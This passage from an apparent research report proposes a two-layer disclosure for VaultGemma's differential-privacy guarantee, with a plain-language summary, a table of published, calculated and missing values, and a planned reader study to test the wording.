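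These failures concern how companies use labels more than whether people can read them. A DP label would have similar weaknesses if nobody checked what developers entered and the label appeared where few people looked. Factual questions, like those in datasheets, would help because outsiders can catch false answers more easily. Two of the experts suggested putting the label in model cards, which people see when they download a model.

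One expert noted that when every privacy budget is large, developers need attack results to show that their method did anything useful. The same expert worried that this could become privacy theatre, with good test results used to excuse a weak guarantee, because such results often describe an average and understate the worst case.

A developer should publish leakage tests next to the guarantee, never as a substitute for it. Tests can show that a language model trained with a very large ε leaks much less than an ordinary one, and leaving them out would hide that evidence. The developer should also report how it chose the test passages, because VaultGemma did much better on random text than on repeated text.

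Another expert saw a similar risk in publishing how useful the results are, because a company could use that information to persuade people to "give up your privacy for better utility". A language model's benchmark scores are public anyway, so a disclosure only needs to warn readers not to treat low scores as a sign of strong privacy.

### A worked disclosure for VaultGemma

The following text could serve as the short layer of VaultGemma's disclosure. The pyramid puts ε last, so this text leaves it to the technical layer.

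> Google trained this model with a method that limits how much it can learn from any one passage of about 750 words in its training text. The limit applies to each passage separately, not to everything written about a person, so the model may learn and repeat private information that appears in many passages. For example, the method guarantees no protection for a home address that appears on 40 web pages. The limit does not cover what you type into a product that uses this model, or any data that someone later uses to train it further. It does not hide the original text from Google or from anyone who breaks into Google's computers. Google also trained another model, Gemma 2, on the same text without this limit. If a random ten-digit code appears in one passage and someone uses the model to make a million different guesses, their chance of finding the code is at most about 7 in 10,000, compared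 with 1 in 10,000 if the model had never seen the passage. The limit is weaker for yes-or-no questions. Someone who is 50% sure that a certain passage was in the training text could become up to 88% sure.

The last paragraph gives two examples so that a developer can't pick only the more flattering one. Both ignore δ, which is far too small to change them.

The technical layer is for specialists, buyers and regulators. "Published" means the value appears in Google's documents, and "calculated" means it follows from published values.

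| Field | Value | Status |
|---|---|---|
| ε and δ | ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ | Published |
| Privacy unit | One sequence of 1,024 tokens, after sampling and packing | Published |
| Adjacency | Zero-out: a blank replaces one sequence | Published |
| Guarantee if another sequence may replace the original | ε ≤ 4.0 and δ ≤ 9.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | Calculated |
| Stages covered | The final pretraining run | Published |
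| Tokenizer | Not covered | Published |
| Trial runs to choose settings | No ε for these runs | **Missing** |
| Other models from the same data | Gemma 2, without DP | Published |
| Accountant | A method designed for Google's form of random batch sampling | Published |
| Noise settings | Noise multiplier 0.614, 100,000 steps, about 518,000 sequences per batch | Published |
| Trade-off curve, or μ with its regret | None | **Missing** |
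| Repeated documents | Google's software drew some documents up to seven times | Published |
| Number of repeated or nearly identical sequences | None | **Missing** |
| Guarantee for seven copies | ε = 14 and δ ≈ 2 × 10⁻⁵ by the group-privacy rule | Calculated; a tighter value from the accountant is **missing** |
| Leakage test on random text | No completions in about 1 million passages, so a true rate of up to 3 in a million is possible | Published; upper limit calculated |
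| Leakage test on text repeated in the training data | None by Google; in an outside test, 7.6% of 14,460 passages repeated in a public collection | **Missing** |
| Audit with canaries | None | **Missing** |
| Outside check of the code and accounting | None | **Missing** |

Google's *VaultGemma* report already contains most of the published values, so moving them into the model card would take little work. Google could also fill some of the gaps easily. It could use its privacy accountant to compute the curve, μ and a tighter guarantee for seven copies, without training anything. To test repeated text, it would have to count repeats in its own data and then run the same procedure on them that it used on the random sample.

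Google can no longer run a standard canary audit on this version of the model, but it could try one of the newer methods that audit a finished model. Unlike outsiders, it knows exactly which texts the model was trained on.

If a form drops the rows that a developer can't or won't fill in, the disclosure with the least information will look the cleanest. If those values are marked "missing" instead, a buyer at least knows what to ask about. The label can look like an accusation, but some omissions have innocent reasons. For example, no accepted standard requires a developer to publish μ.

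### Experiments and judgment behind the draft

Experiments support some choices in the worked disclosure, though all the experiments with lay readers were about sharing personal data. The other choices are matters of judgment.

| Choice | Basis |
|---|---|
| Describe consequences instead of defining DP | Experiments with an imaginary health app |
| Name each uncovered risk separately | The same experiments |
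| Give the odds with and without the text, out of the same number | The workplace survey and research on how people read ratios |
| Test both random and repeated text | Two memorization tests of VaultGemma with very different results |
| Put the privacy unit first | Judgment, with support from six of eight experts |
| Turn 1,024 tokens into "about 750 words" | Judgment |
| Use two layers | Judgment; experts liked the design when they heard about it |
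| Leave ε out of the short layer | Judgment, against the view of eight of ten experts |

The last choice, leaving ε out of the top layer, is the most open to dispute. An unexplained ε had no detectable effect on people's willingness to share data, so there is little evidence that it helps lay readers. It could mislead readers who compare two models, because the model with the smaller ε may have the narrower guarantee. But experts who want ε in the top layer can fairly reply that hiding it makes a disclosure look evasive, and that journalists may never read the technical layer.

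A reader test could settle this and several of the other questions. It would use two invented models from an invented company, because well-known company names seem to have affected answers in the health-app experiments. Model A was pretrained entirely with DP, at ε = 2 per sequence. Model B was pretrained without DP, then fine-tuned with DP on customer messages, at ε = 0.1 per message. A clinic has fine-tuned a copy of Model A without DP on patient messages.

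Each participant would read about one model and judge whether its guarantee gives useful protection in each of four situations. The correct answers are known in advance.

| Situation | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| A random code appears in one passage of web text | Yes | No |
| A home address appears on 40 web pages | No | No |
| A random code appears in one message used for fine-tuning | No | Yes |
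| Somebody types a secret into the finished product | No | No |

Researchers would randomly assign participants to one of six texts: no mention of privacy, the label "differential privacy" with ε and δ, a typical model-card description, the short layer, the short layer with ε added, or a colored rating. Participants would see their text once, on a single screen, because people rarely read a product page as carefully as paid participants read instructions. Counting wrong "yes" answers separately from wrong "no" answers would show whether a text makes people trust the model too much or too little.

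Participants would then see both models, described in the same format as before, and choose the one that better protects someone whose blog post is in the web text. The right answer is Model A, even though its ε is 20 times as large. This part directly tests the experts' warning about wrong comparisons.

The test would need about 390 people per text to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in correct answers from 50% to 60%. If the researchers compared five texts with the sixth and corrected for the number of comparisons, they would need about 580 per text, or roughly 3,500 in total for one model. Testing both models in the first part would double that total, unless the researchers averaged the results over the two. They should recruit enough people with low numeracy to analyze them separately, since that group had the most trouble with earlier explanations.

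If the study shows that adding ε to the short layer leaves the four answers unchanged but makes more people choose Model B, ε belongs in the technical layer. If adding it harms neither the answers nor the choice of model, ε should go in the short layer, as most of the experts preferred, because specialists and journalists would find it sooner there. Colored ratings would have to pass the same test. If readers of the short layer correctly doubt that Model A protects the repeated address but also come to doubt that it protects the code, the warning about repetition is too strong and needs rewording.

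Researchers should test the technical layer separately with buyers and regulators. They could ask participants to find the privacy unit, name the missing values and decide whether the budgets of two models should be added together. The Wikipedia study suggests that participants would be good at finding values but bad at combining them. If so, developers should publish the combined budget whenever they release two models trained on the same data.
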